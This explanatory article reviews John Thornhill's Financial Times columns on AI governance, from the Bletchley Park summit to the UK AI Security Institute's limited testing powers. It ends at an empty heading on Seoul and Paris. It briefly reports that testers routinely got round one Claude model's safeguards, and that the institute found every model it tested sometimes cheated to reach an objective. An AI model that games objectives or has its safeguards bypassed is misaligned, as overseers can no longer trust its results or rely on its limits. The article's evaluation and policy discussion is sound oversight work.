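# John Thornhill's Financial Times columns on the AI summits from Bletchley Park to Paris

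## Who is John Thornhill, and what did he want from AI governance before the summit?

John Thornhill is the innovation editor of the Financial Times (FT), a business newspaper, where he writes a weekly column on the impact of technology. He joined the paper in 1989 and became its Moscow correspondent in 1994, according to Media Focus' *John Thornhill*, the notes to a podcast interview. Slush's *John Thornhill*, his speaker biography from a 2025 start-up conference, lists later posts as Asia editor, Europe editor, Paris bureau chief and deputy editor. He became innovation editor in 2016 and founded Sifted, an FT-backed news site about European start-ups. In 2023 he and his FT colleague Madhumita Murgia presented *Superintelligent AI*, a five-part series of the FT podcast Tech Tonic.

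That same year governments began to hold summits on AI, and Thornhill's columns are a running commentary on what such meetings ought to achieve. The UK government convened the first at Bletchley Park, the country's wartime codebreaking centre, where the participants agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risks. The series so far:

- Bletchley Park, England (AI Safety Summit): 1–2 November 2023
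- Seoul, South Korea (AI Seoul Summit): May 2024
- Paris, France (AI Action Summit): February 2025
- New Delhi, India (AI Impact Summit): February 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. These ideas are distinct, though people often confuse them. A frontier model need not be AGI, and someone who doesn't believe AI poses an existential risk can still want strict rules for frontier models because they worry about fraud or bias.

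### What he had asked for before ChatGPT

Thornhill was writing about AI years before the summits. In July 2016, *Artificial intelligence* (Thornhill, 2016) profiled Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his work on human extinction and on machines cleverer than people. In another early column, on the work of the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, he concluded that AI was too important to leave to computer scientists alone.

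Thornhill first called in detail for new institutions in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Smarter machines risk creating dumber humans*, Thornhill (2022) discussed foundation models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and images and can be adapted by developers to many tasks. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave only known users access to their models, while Meta and the research group EleutherAI shared theirs more widely. Thornhill noted that outside experts need access to find flaws, but the same access helps the unscrupulous. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, told him that such models should go through randomised controlled trials before release, as drugs do. He also reported a proposal from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centred AI for an expert review board, which would set norms and agree common rules on access before companies released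 a model.

The Stanford board would have worked mainly by agreement. Thornhill did not commit himself to its details, but he supported the principle, writing that without effective collective governance it was far from clear that democracy would win its race with disruption. His position in 2023 was therefore a firmer version of a view he held before the excitement over ChatGPT.

Two of Thornhill's columns from spring 2023 show how far his position on AI governance had hardened, and both are available in full as reprints. Searches by title found no open full text of two columns he wrote closer to the summits, *We need a political Alan Turing* and *How to keep the lid on the Pandora's box of AI*.

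### Panic, money and serious concern

The FT published Thornhill's *Multiple red flags are not yet slowing the generative AI train* on 30 March 2023, and The Irish Times reprinted it on 6 April. The link-sharing site upcarta (2023) records the FT date and Thornhill's byline. In the week the FT published the piece, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, posted an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on developing leading-edge models. More than 1,100 people had signed it, including several prominent AI researchers.

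Thornhill began with the promised benefits of AI, citing a Goldman Sachs forecast that its widespread use could raise annual global output by 7 per cent. He then divided the fears about AI into three groups.

Moral panic was the easiest to dismiss. Thornhill wrote that it greets almost every new technology, and gave the example of Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod, which some church elders opposed because it interfered with the "artillery of heaven". He thought it generally better to debate the proper use of a valuable technology than to curse its arrival.

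Commercial interest was harder to discount because it affected both OpenAI and some of its critics. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to work with others on safety. In 2019 it adopted a capped-profit structure, which let it raise venture capital and offer stock options. It then took large investments from Microsoft and became more closed. But some of its critics were also rivals who stood to gain if it slowed down, so a reader has reason to be wary of both a company's reassurances and a competitor's warnings.

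Thornhill gave the most weight to the concerns of serious AI experts who knew the latest work and disliked how fast the field was moving and in what direction. He thought large technology companies were making the problem worse by shrinking their ethics teams. Google had earlier fired Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two researchers who were among the first to warn that its models could build in existing social biases.

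Thornhill offered no technical demonstration that the models were dangerous. He relied on the judgement of people in a position to know, many of whom, as he had just pointed out, have money at stake. This helps to explain his remedy. If the public can't take either the companies or their critics at their word, somebody independent has to inspect the companies' work.

The UK had just published draft rules that it described as pro-innovation, and the EU was preparing stricter legislation for high-risk uses. Thornhill compared both to "waving a small red flag at an accelerating train". He said companies would have to show credibly that they had designed their models to serve humanity's interests or face a much fiercer public backlash. He also called for expert bodies, independent of the industry, that could "audit AI companies' algorithms, and restrict their use".

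That demand has two parts, auditing companies' AI systems and restricting their use. Auditing requires access to the systems and staff who can understand them, while restricting use requires legal authority over companies that disagree with the findings. A government could easily create an institution with the access but not the authority, which would meet only half of what Thornhill wanted.

Thornhill also asked for something narrower than the letter's signatories did. He reported their call for a moratorium without endorsing it, and he proposed restricting how companies use their algorithms, with no general halt to research. He left open whether the institutions should be national or international, which models they should examine, and how an auditor could establish that a model serves humanity's best interests. The last omission is serious because there was no accepted test for this in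 2023, so even an auditor with every power he asked for might have been unable to confirm that a company's models met the standard.

### The quarrel between safety and ethics

Three weeks later, on 20 April, Thornhill (2023) turned from the models already in use to machines that might outthink people, in *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*. The FT first published the column, and the website Today in the Markets reposted the full text.

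Thornhill started from an argument by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who, as Bletchley Park notes, had been one of its codebreakers. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reproduces the argument and dates it to 1965, though Thornhill says 1964. Good defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultra-intelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

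Those steps don't set a date, so Thornhill relied on an estimate from the founder of a leading AI company, whom he did not name. The founder thought Good's machines might still be a few conceptual breakthroughs away, but that it was no longer "absolutely crazy" to expect AGI by 2030. By the standard of Thornhill's March column this is weak evidence, since founders of AI companies gain when people believe AGI is near. But his case did not depend on that estimate, as his reply to the sceptics shows.

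By then more than 27,000 people had signed the open letter, and the dispute around it had become bitter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under current conditions was the death of everyone on Earth. He wanted strict monitoring of advanced chips and was willing to consider air strikes on data centres that defied a ban. Thornhill called this "hyperventilating talk".

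The letter infuriated another group of researchers, among them Gebru, Mitchell, Angelina McMillan-Major and Emily Bender. Critics on this side hold that AGI may never exist, and that discussing it distracts from what AI companies are doing now. These four had warned for years that powerful models could concentrate corporate power, deepen inequality and pollute public information. In their reply to the letter, they called talk of an AI utopia or apocalypse a fantasy and asked people to focus on the exploitative practices of the companies that say they are building such systems.

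To make sense of the quarrel, Thornhill turned to John Tasioulas, the philosopher who directed Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI. Tasioulas regretted that an "AI safety crowd" and an "AI ethics crowd" seemed to be at war, and suggested they were mostly arguing about different things. The safety camp tends to see the problem as lying in the technology itself, so it looks for a technical solution. The ethics camp says AI makes sense only within its social and economic setting, which points towards remedies such as competition law and labour rights.

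Thornhill thought policymakers must take both sets of concerns seriously and separate them by time. For the immediate problems, he wanted existing regulators to work out how AI affects their own fields, enforce the current rules on human rights, privacy, data and competition, and consider where those rules need updating. For the longer term, he wanted a debate on "more radical approaches". He answered the claim that AGI is a fantasy without asserting that AGI is coming. It was "madness", he wrote, to trust profit-driven companies alone to protect society while they pursued the possibility of AGI, "however remote". On this reasoning, even a small chance of AGI is enough reason not to rely on the companies alone, provided that the stakes are very large and the companies are in fact trying to build it. Tasioulas quoted the line with approval the next day.

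This deals with half of the ethics researchers' objection. They also said that attention is scarce, and that hearings on extinction take time away from working conditions and biased software. Splitting the work between existing regulators and a longer-term debate is a sensible reply, but it assumes that ministers and officials have time for both. Thornhill also did not address the suspicion that companies profit from apocalyptic talk, although his March column had supplied grounds for it. *Time is running out* (The Sunday Times, May 2023), an article by two Oxford professors that Tasioulas's institute carries on its website, took a similar middle position but was more sceptical of the experts. It advised taking their fears seriously while remembering that experts are human too, and prone to doom-mongering and awe at powerful technology.

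### A Cern for AI

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, proposed the radical approach that Thornhill singled out. A week earlier, in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth (2023) had described his alarm that a few laboratories were racing to build AGI. He had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and held a small stake in Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, so he was arguing partly against his own financial interests.

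Hogarth based his case on the gap between the growth in computing power and the small number of people working on alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that fit human values. By his figures, the computing power used to train the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years. In 2021, fewer than 100 people at the core AGI laboratories worked on alignment, making up about 2 per cent of the staff at DeepMind and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Hogarth believed that many of the people in charge would privately welcome government intervention because none of them had found a way to slow down alone.

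He sketched two regimes borrowed from biology. Governments would regulate narrow, useful AI much as they regulate new medicines, through trials and approval. They would treat attempts to build what he called "God-like AI" as they treat experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In a thought experiment named the Island, all such work would take place in one highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Attempts anywhere else would be illegal, and nothing would leave for commercial use until it was provably safe. His real-world precedent was Cern, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which has kept the profit motive out of its research for almost 70 years. He wanted a practical plan to turn the leading companies into a similar organisation. In the meantime, he wanted legislators to question AI leaders under oath about their timelines and the security problems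 they had found.

Thornhill called the international agency "a smart idea" because it would remove the dangerous dynamics of a private race. If one public body does the work, no company can win by being first, so none has a reason to cut corners on safety. But his summary left out the Island's ban on outside attempts. Without such a ban, or a merger of the existing laboratories, an international laboratory would be one more competitor.

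But Thornhill found it hard to imagine how anyone could create such an agency quickly. He did not explain why, but Hogarth's essay gives reasons. The plan would take extraordinary coordination between companies and between countries. At least eight organisations had by then raised a combined $20bn to pursue AGI, and American and European researchers worried that China would get there first if they held back. Hogarth thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the most advanced chips, which left very little time to found an intergovernmental laboratory. He expected the race to continue and thought it would probably take a catastrophe to make governments act.

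### Three tests for the summits

Together, the spring columns give a standard for judging the diplomacy that followed. Thornhill never drew up a checklist, so these three tests are this reference's own selection.

1. Are there independent bodies with real powers? The March column sets the bar: experts outside the companies who can inspect a model and can also restrict its use. Voluntary testing would meet it in part.
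2. Do governments attend to present and future harms together? The April column asks for enforcement of existing law now, alongside serious debate about AGI. A summit devoted only to extinction would fail this test, and so would one that dropped the subject.
3. Is there an alternative to a race among private companies? This test has the thinnest support in his own words, because he praised Hogarth's laboratory without demanding it. What he did insist on was that companies chasing AGI for profit could not be society's only safeguard, and promises that those companies write and police themselves leave that problem where it was.

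## How did Thornhill judge the Bletchley Park summit and its declaration?

Thornhill's verdict on the Bletchley summit is not freely available, and searches found no free column by him from the weeks after it. The most promising title is *We need a political Alan Turing to design AI safeguards*. The FT listed it and *How to keep the lid on the Pandora's box of AI* as further reading for the 21 November 2023 episode of Tech Tonic, the second in a series presented by Murgia and Thornhill. The list gives no writer or date for either piece, so it doesn't establish that Thornhill wrote them.

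The mathematician Turing helped break the German Enigma cipher at Bletchley, so the headline presumably plays on the summit's venue. It is otherwise a poor guide to Thornhill's view, because editors usually write newspaper headlines and readers could interpret this one to fit almost any idea of what politics lacks.

We can still compare what governments agreed at Bletchley with what Thornhill had asked for that spring, and look at the questions he took up on air a fortnight later. The comparison can show how far the summit met his demands, but not whether he was pleased with it.

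### Who came and what they signed

In the fortnight before the summit, the United Nations made an announcement on AI and, a few days later, on 30 October, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, according to the University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). Biden did not attend the summit. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, listed Vice-President Kamala Harris, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, UN secretary-general António Guterres and representatives from China among the attendees. The heads of the leading AI companies also came. Some accounts give the number of countries as 27, which probably leaves out the host, since 28 countries and the EU signed the declaration.

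China's signature attracted the most attention. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, treated China's presence as important in itself but thought it unclear whether it would cooperate with the United States. A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign policy think tank, called the invitation politically difficult but correct. China had shown that it was at least willing to discuss the dangers of AI, but neither it nor any other signatory promised restraint. Laboratories with the fear of Chinese competition that Hogarth had described therefore had little new reason to slow down.

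The declaration is short. It covers frontier models and some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. The governments wrote that people might misuse such models on purpose, or that developers might lose control of them because the models behave in ways people don't intend. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models making disinformation worse. They warned that the models' most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

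That sentence went further than many governments had gone before, but not as far as the most alarmed researchers. The governments did not mention extinction or AGI, so ministers could sign it whether they found Yudkowsky's warnings absurd or deeply worrying. This breadth helps explain how the British hosts got so many signatures, but it also means we can infer little from them about what each government believed.

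The governments wrote that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which they should meet through safety testing and other suitable measures. They encouraged developers to be open, to the degree appropriate in context, about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

The signatories accepted no binding duties and set no limits on what companies may build, no penalties for ignoring dangers and no deadlines for passing laws. They agreed to work on a shared scientific understanding of the risks and on policies for their own countries, while recognising that national approaches might differ, and to meet again in 2024. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described the meeting's purpose in similarly modest terms, as identifying next steps for the safe development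 of frontier AI.

Thornhill warned in April against relying on the companies alone, which makes the declaration's passage on developers the most revealing. The governments at Bletchley agreed that the companies' work could end in catastrophe, but gave them the leading role in preventing it. The declaration makes it harder for a developer to claim later that safety was someone else's job, but it gives outsiders no way to check whether the developer has done that job.

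### The testing agreement

On the second day, a smaller group of ten governments, the EU and several leading AI companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing the next generation of models before and after release.

- **Governments:** Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, with the EU.
- **Companies:** Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its laboratory DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

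The tests were to cover risks to national security, safety and society. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, justified the plan by pointing out that until then only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety. Thornhill had made much the same complaint in March.

The agreement partly met his call for independent audits but did nothing to create a power to restrict what companies do. It was voluntary, so a company could decide how much to show and when. In the most awkward case, government testers would find something alarming a week before a launch and the company would disagree. The testers had no legal power, so the company would decide. Testing before release is still worth more than testing after it, because a developer can fix a fault more cheaply before customers depend on the product, and can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained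 model) after publishing them. Two of the companies in the group, Meta and Mistral, published weights as a matter of strategy.

This agreement included testing, which the widest agreement at Bletchley did not, but China, the second most important country in AI, did not join it. The UK had arranged the second day as a smaller meeting of what it called like-minded countries, so China's absence reflects British choices as well as any reluctance in Beijing to accept outside scrutiny.

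### A scientific report

The UK also commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. His team was to summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, but not recommend policies. A panel of experts nominated by the participating countries would advise the team. The Carnegie Endowment later counted the report among the British initiatives that had spread, because the UN planned a scientific panel that would build on it.

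The review commissioned at the summit addressed a weakness in Thornhill's March column, which relied on experts who often had a stake in the outcome. Laypeople had no good way to tell which of them to believe. A public review, written by many people and open to correction by dozens of governments, gives those readers a better starting point than an open letter or a company's blog.

Bengio was not a neutral choice, since he had signed the letter calling for a moratorium, and a sceptic could reasonably have asked why the government appointed him. The wide advisory panel and the ban on policy recommendations partly answered that concern, though the editor of such a review still has considerable influence over how much space each risk gets.

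### What Thornhill asked in Tech Tonic

On 14 November, less than two weeks after the summit, the FT released the first episode of the podcast series. Murgia and Thornhill asked how close people were to building human-level AI, and whether a superintelligent machine would threaten humanity's existence. Bengio told them he was concerned, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, was not. Yudkowsky was also a guest.

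In the second episode, the presenters asked why companies that worry about the dangers of human-level AI are building it. They put the question to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. LeCun appeared again, as did the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the moratorium letter.

The published episode notes contain no verdict from Thornhill, and interviewing guests such as Yudkowsky does not mean he shares their opinions. The questions do resemble his columns, though. The one about why anxious companies keep building comes close to his April argument about profit and AGI. The choice of guests also resembles the approach he took from Tasioulas, of hearing from both the safety camp and the ethics camp. But he made the series with Murgia and a team of producers, so the choice is only weak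 evidence of his own views.

The second episode became more pertinent when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. The board belonged to the non-profit that formally controlled the company, and its members had a duty to put the company's mission ahead of investors' returns. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, investors and employees had overridden one of the company's internal safeguards. For anyone who shared Thornhill's doubts about leaving safety to the companies, this was stronger evidence than anything that happened at Bletchley.

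### Was it progress?

In *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, Kinnard (2023) reported Sunak's claim that the summit's achievements would tip the balance in favour of humanity. The claim was ambitious, since those achievements were one non-binding statement and one voluntary agreement.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made a more careful case that the summit had moved AI safety forward. In *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, published by the Blavatnik School of Government, he sorted the participants into the three camps named in the title. The doomers dominated some discussions but by no means all. The optimists included Meta, which sent LeCun and Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister. The securo-pragmatists stood between the two. If Martin's account is right, the common picture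 of Bletchley as a gathering of people frightened of killer machines is wrong, and the declaration's mild wording partly reflects a real disagreement among the participants.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, took the opposite view, that the summit offered good optics and little substance. The optics were certainly plentiful, since the venue was a symbol of British ingenuity and Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on a London stage on the closing evening. The criticism of the substance is right about the declaration but too harsh about the summit's other results. The testing agreement gave officials a new claim on the companies' time, and Bengio's report had an editor and a deadline. Nobody could have known in November 2023 whether either would amount to much, because that depended on what governments did next.

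The early signs in Britain were discouraging for anyone who wanted AI legislation. Sunak had said before the summit that he would not rush to regulate. The King's Speech of 7 November, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, contained no AI bill, although the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had called for one in August. The next day, the committee questioned Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, about what the summit had achieved (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The University of Oxford published a reaction from an academic who thought that the time for British regulation might "not be too early but potentially too late".

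Among that month's verdicts on the summit, the one from University of Cambridge researchers best fits Thornhill's columns. They welcomed the summit as a promising start, but said the world could not rely on voluntary self-regulation of so powerful a technology. They wanted regulators with the expertise and power to intervene at every stage of a model's development, as happens with new medicines. Thornhill had made nearly the same demand in March, in less detail. He might have been more forgiving of the diplomats, however, because in April he had found it hard to imagine how anyone could set up an international agency quickly, and so may have expected little from a first meeting.

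### The complaint about present harms

Many critics thought the summit had the wrong subject. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, wrote to Sunak that the event had shut out the communities and workers most affected by AI, such as people fired by algorithm or denied a loan because of their identity or postcode. Harris made a similar point in a London speech on the summit's first day. She asked whether a faulty algorithm is not an existential threat to an elderly man if it throws him off his healthcare plan.

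The programme largely supports them. Four of the first day's round tables dealt with risks. Three covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, while the fourth covered elections, bias, crime and inequality together. One of the few academics at the summit, writing for the Oxford Internet Institute, had lowered their expectations beforehand because of the summit's narrow focus on existential risk. The University of Southampton article also argued that nearer dangers such as disinformation had received too little attention. In the declaration, the governments called it urgent to address fairness, privacy and bias, but almost all the work they planned was about frontier AI.

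Thornhill's April column, reposted by Today in the Markets, offers a reply to this because it left the immediate risks to existing regulators. If regulators at home are handling those risks, a summit can concentrate on frontier models without neglecting anyone. The letter's signatories would have disputed that regulators were doing so. A worker sacked by an algorithm may not know that an algorithm made the decision, let alone which regulator to contact.

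Thornhill's columns address the other half of the complaint, about who gets to decide, less fully. The Conversation published an assessment that the declaration was a good start but left out ordinary people, in a field where a handful of companies with vast stores of data and computing power already make most of the decisions. Thornhill wanted to take some of those decisions away from the companies, but the bodies he proposed in March were expert ones. He did not say whether a trade unionist, or a patient who had lost healthcare to a faulty program, should have a seat on them.

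## Did the AI safety institutes become the independent auditors he had asked for?

The AI safety institutes have only partly become the independent auditors Thornhill asked for. These government bodies test advanced AI models and research their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in the week of the Bletchley summit. The British institute has much of the expertise Thornhill wanted and has examined many of the most advanced models, but it needs the companies' permission to do so and can't restrict what they release.

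Thornhill does not seem to have judged either institute in any column that is free to read. AI Directory, a website that lists AI tools, carries a summary of an FT opinion column of May 2026. The columnist argued that powerful AI companies should not police themselves and called for independent institutions that could step in against serious dangers without giving governments full control of AI, citing the UK institute as an example. The argument is very like Thornhill's in his column of March 2023, but the summary is unsigned and does not name the columnist, so it is not evidence of his view.

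Thornhill's *Going faster will only slow AI down* appeared in The Straits Times on 18 September 2026. He thought it worth paying attention when companies admit to releasing powerful models that they don't fully understand and cannot control, especially when a succession of their former employees call them untrustworthy on safety. He mocked President Donald Trump's claim that the only control the industry needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ!) president". Three years after Bletchley, he still did not trust the companies, and he did not think a president could replace proper safeguards.

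Thornhill's demand of March 2023 gives four criteria for judging the institutes: expertise, independence from the industry, the power to audit and the power to restrict. The comparison below is this report's own.

### From task force to institute

In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he got each of them to agree to let a new task force of British officials test their latest models before release. The government had set up what became the Frontier AI Taskforce a month earlier, modelling it on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit. Its chair was Hogarth, whose plan for a Cern-like laboratory Thornhill had just praised. In November Sunak turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. Hogarth had proposed that governments take over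 the most dangerous research, but the institute tests models from companies that still do that research.

Harris announced the American institute in London on the first day of the summit. The British institute had £100mn in public funding, which TIME put at around ten times the American institute's budget.

Other governments followed. In *Our First Year*, the UK institute's account of its work to November 2024, Ilott and Leung counted ten such bodies in a new International Network, which would discuss how to measure and reduce AI risks. The British and American institutes had signed an agreement in April 2024 and had since tested several models together. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reported that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China had also founded institutes, and warned that competing national standards could leave companies facing overlapping tests. The UK institute, now called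 the AI Security Institute, has also kept making agreements with individual partners, including Australia in May 2026 and Germany that June. Members of a network can share methods and divide the work, but membership doesn't give an institute any legal power that it lacks at home.

### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Ilott and Leung, who were then the institute's director and chief technology officer, described three main kinds:

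- **Automated benchmarks** put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick reading of its abilities.
- **Red-teaming** sets experts in a particular threat to probe the model in depth, using realistic scenarios.
- **Human uplift studies** work much like randomised controlled trials. People such as novices or computer science students attempt potentially harmful tasks with an AI model, and researchers measure how much it helps them.

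Uplift studies are the closest equivalent to the drug-style trials Véliz had recommended to Thornhill, except that a regulator can keep a drug off the market if its trial goes badly.

The tests can reveal a danger but can't show that a model is safe. Ilott and Leung said the tests are not "government safety certificates". Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks, and that some of the necessary experiments could only be done inside the companies. Thornhill wanted companies to show that their models serve humanity's interests, and no existing evaluation comes close to establishing that.

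### Expertise

The UK institute does best on this part of his demand. It recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind even though it pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Other governments and some leading developers use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. A New York Times report in The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), described the institute as a model for other countries.

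The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. British and American testers found that people could "routinely" get round the safeguards of one version of Anthropic's Claude. By 2026 the institute had found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cited the institute's July 2026 research, in which every model tested sometimes cheated to achieve an objective.

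In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from public release because of the damage it might do. The Spectator Australia reported that the UK institute still tested Mythos and found it substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before.

On 4 August the institute disclosed an accident of its own involving unauthorised access to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, during its evaluation of Anthropic and OpenAI models. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, thought it had drawn good lessons from the episode. "This is a good group," he said in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

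Keeping experts may be harder than recruiting them. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the institute's alignment team had joined others to found a non-profit, Sequent, because they believed alignment work was "not on track".

### Independence

The UK institute is a public body, so it doesn't profit when a model sells, which meets much of Thornhill's objection to relying on the companies. But it loses its access if it falls out with them, and this limits its independence. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. The institute often keeps its results private, along with whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a full report on a model's dangerous abilities could help a criminal, but it also prevents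 outsiders from judging how tough the institute is on the companies.

The AI Security Institute is not independent of ministers either. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also wants Britain's AI industry to grow. Thornhill had asked only for independence from the industry, but the events of 2025 showed how easily a new government, or an existing one with new priorities, can change an institute's purpose.

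On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The press release, quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) called this a potentially dangerous narrowing. Safety covers any harm, including from a faulty machine, while security usually implies an attacker. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, feared that superficial checks in the name of security would pass systems before they were ready. It wanted evaluation kept apart from industry partnerships.

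In June the Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so both institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their names within five months. The administration also made the center the industry's main point of contact in government for voluntary testing. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

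The British change is fairly consistent with Thornhill's columns. In April 2023 he left bias and similar harms to existing regulators, so his position did not require a specialist institute to cover them too.

### The power to audit

The institutes gained real access to AI models, but on the companies' terms. In June 2023 Sunak announced that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled what the phrase meant. British officials asked for the models' weights, which would have let them inspect the models much more deeply. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments might then demand the same. The officials dropped the request because they could do most of the testing they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, and they privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

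They also worried that company staff might watch the tests and adjust a model so it passed. Under the compromise TIME describes, the companies agreed not to log the tests or identify individual testers. The institute agreed to keep classified material out of the models and to use harmless substitutes for dangerous questions.

Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet let the institute test a model before release. By January 2025 the institute had tested at least three before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In May 2026 Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI also agreed to give US officials early access (Olson, 2026, *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*).

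In September 2026 the UK lost its access. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) cited an FT report that Anthropic had not offered the institute its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Within days Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading companies to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

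Even a seventeen-day interruption is long in the weeks before a launch, when a tester's warning is most useful. In his spring columns, Thornhill worried about companies that would resist inspection. He had not considered the weakness exposed here, where another country's government interrupted the inspector's work with companies that had been willing to cooperate.

### The power to restrict

Neither institute has the power to enforce its findings. The UK body can report what it finds to ministers and developers, but it can't delay a launch or order a repair. Anthropic itself decided to hold Mythos back, and the institute's tests only supported that decision.

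Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ilott and Leung wrote that November that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they considered a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. The institute was also working on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that could trigger stricter regulation. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri found that it still had no legal power to compel companies even to share their models.

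The American government started to restrict releases in 2026, though not through an independent body. In the spring, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described the US as finally regulating the deployment of models, "sort of". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July fears about hacking had pushed the administration into improvised regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Thornhill wanted one independent institution with both expertise and authority. Instead, a British body has a great deal of expertise but no authority, and the White House has authority that it uses case by case. Given what he wrote in September about a president as the industry's only control, he is unlikely to regard the White House's role as a substitute for what he asked for.

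### Who is in charge?

Critics of voluntary testing say that it leaves the companies in control. TIME wrote that one could see the institute as a "taxpayer-funded helper" to companies that release potentially dangerous AI on their own authority. An article in Tech Policy Press argued more generally that self-regulation fails when commercial incentives and public safety diverge.

Defenders reply that the institutes have used their technical credibility to gain access that no law yet required. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argued in July 2026 that governments would come to govern frontier AI through "technical institutional credibility", and that the UK institute had it. Companies also benefit, because government testers, as CEPA notes, know national security secrets that the companies don't. Sunak has come to think the arrangement is enough. *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the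 Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025) quoted him as saying that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were working well with the testers in London.

The defenders are right about how the institute gained access. A law passed in 2023 would have been little use to officials who didn't know what to test, and good work has since made outside testing respectable. Axios found that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favoured independent scrutiny before release. But credibility works best when both sides want the test. It gives the institute no recourse when a company dislikes a finding or the White House wants to go first. The interruption came only two months after Chatham House made its case.

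Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They propose that it help build a British industry of private firms that check AI systems. The firms would use Inspect as their common tool, and the national accreditation service would certify them. This would produce many more auditors, but their independence would again be in question if the companies they inspected chose and paid them.

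## What did Thornhill write about Seoul and Paris, and what did those summits deliver?

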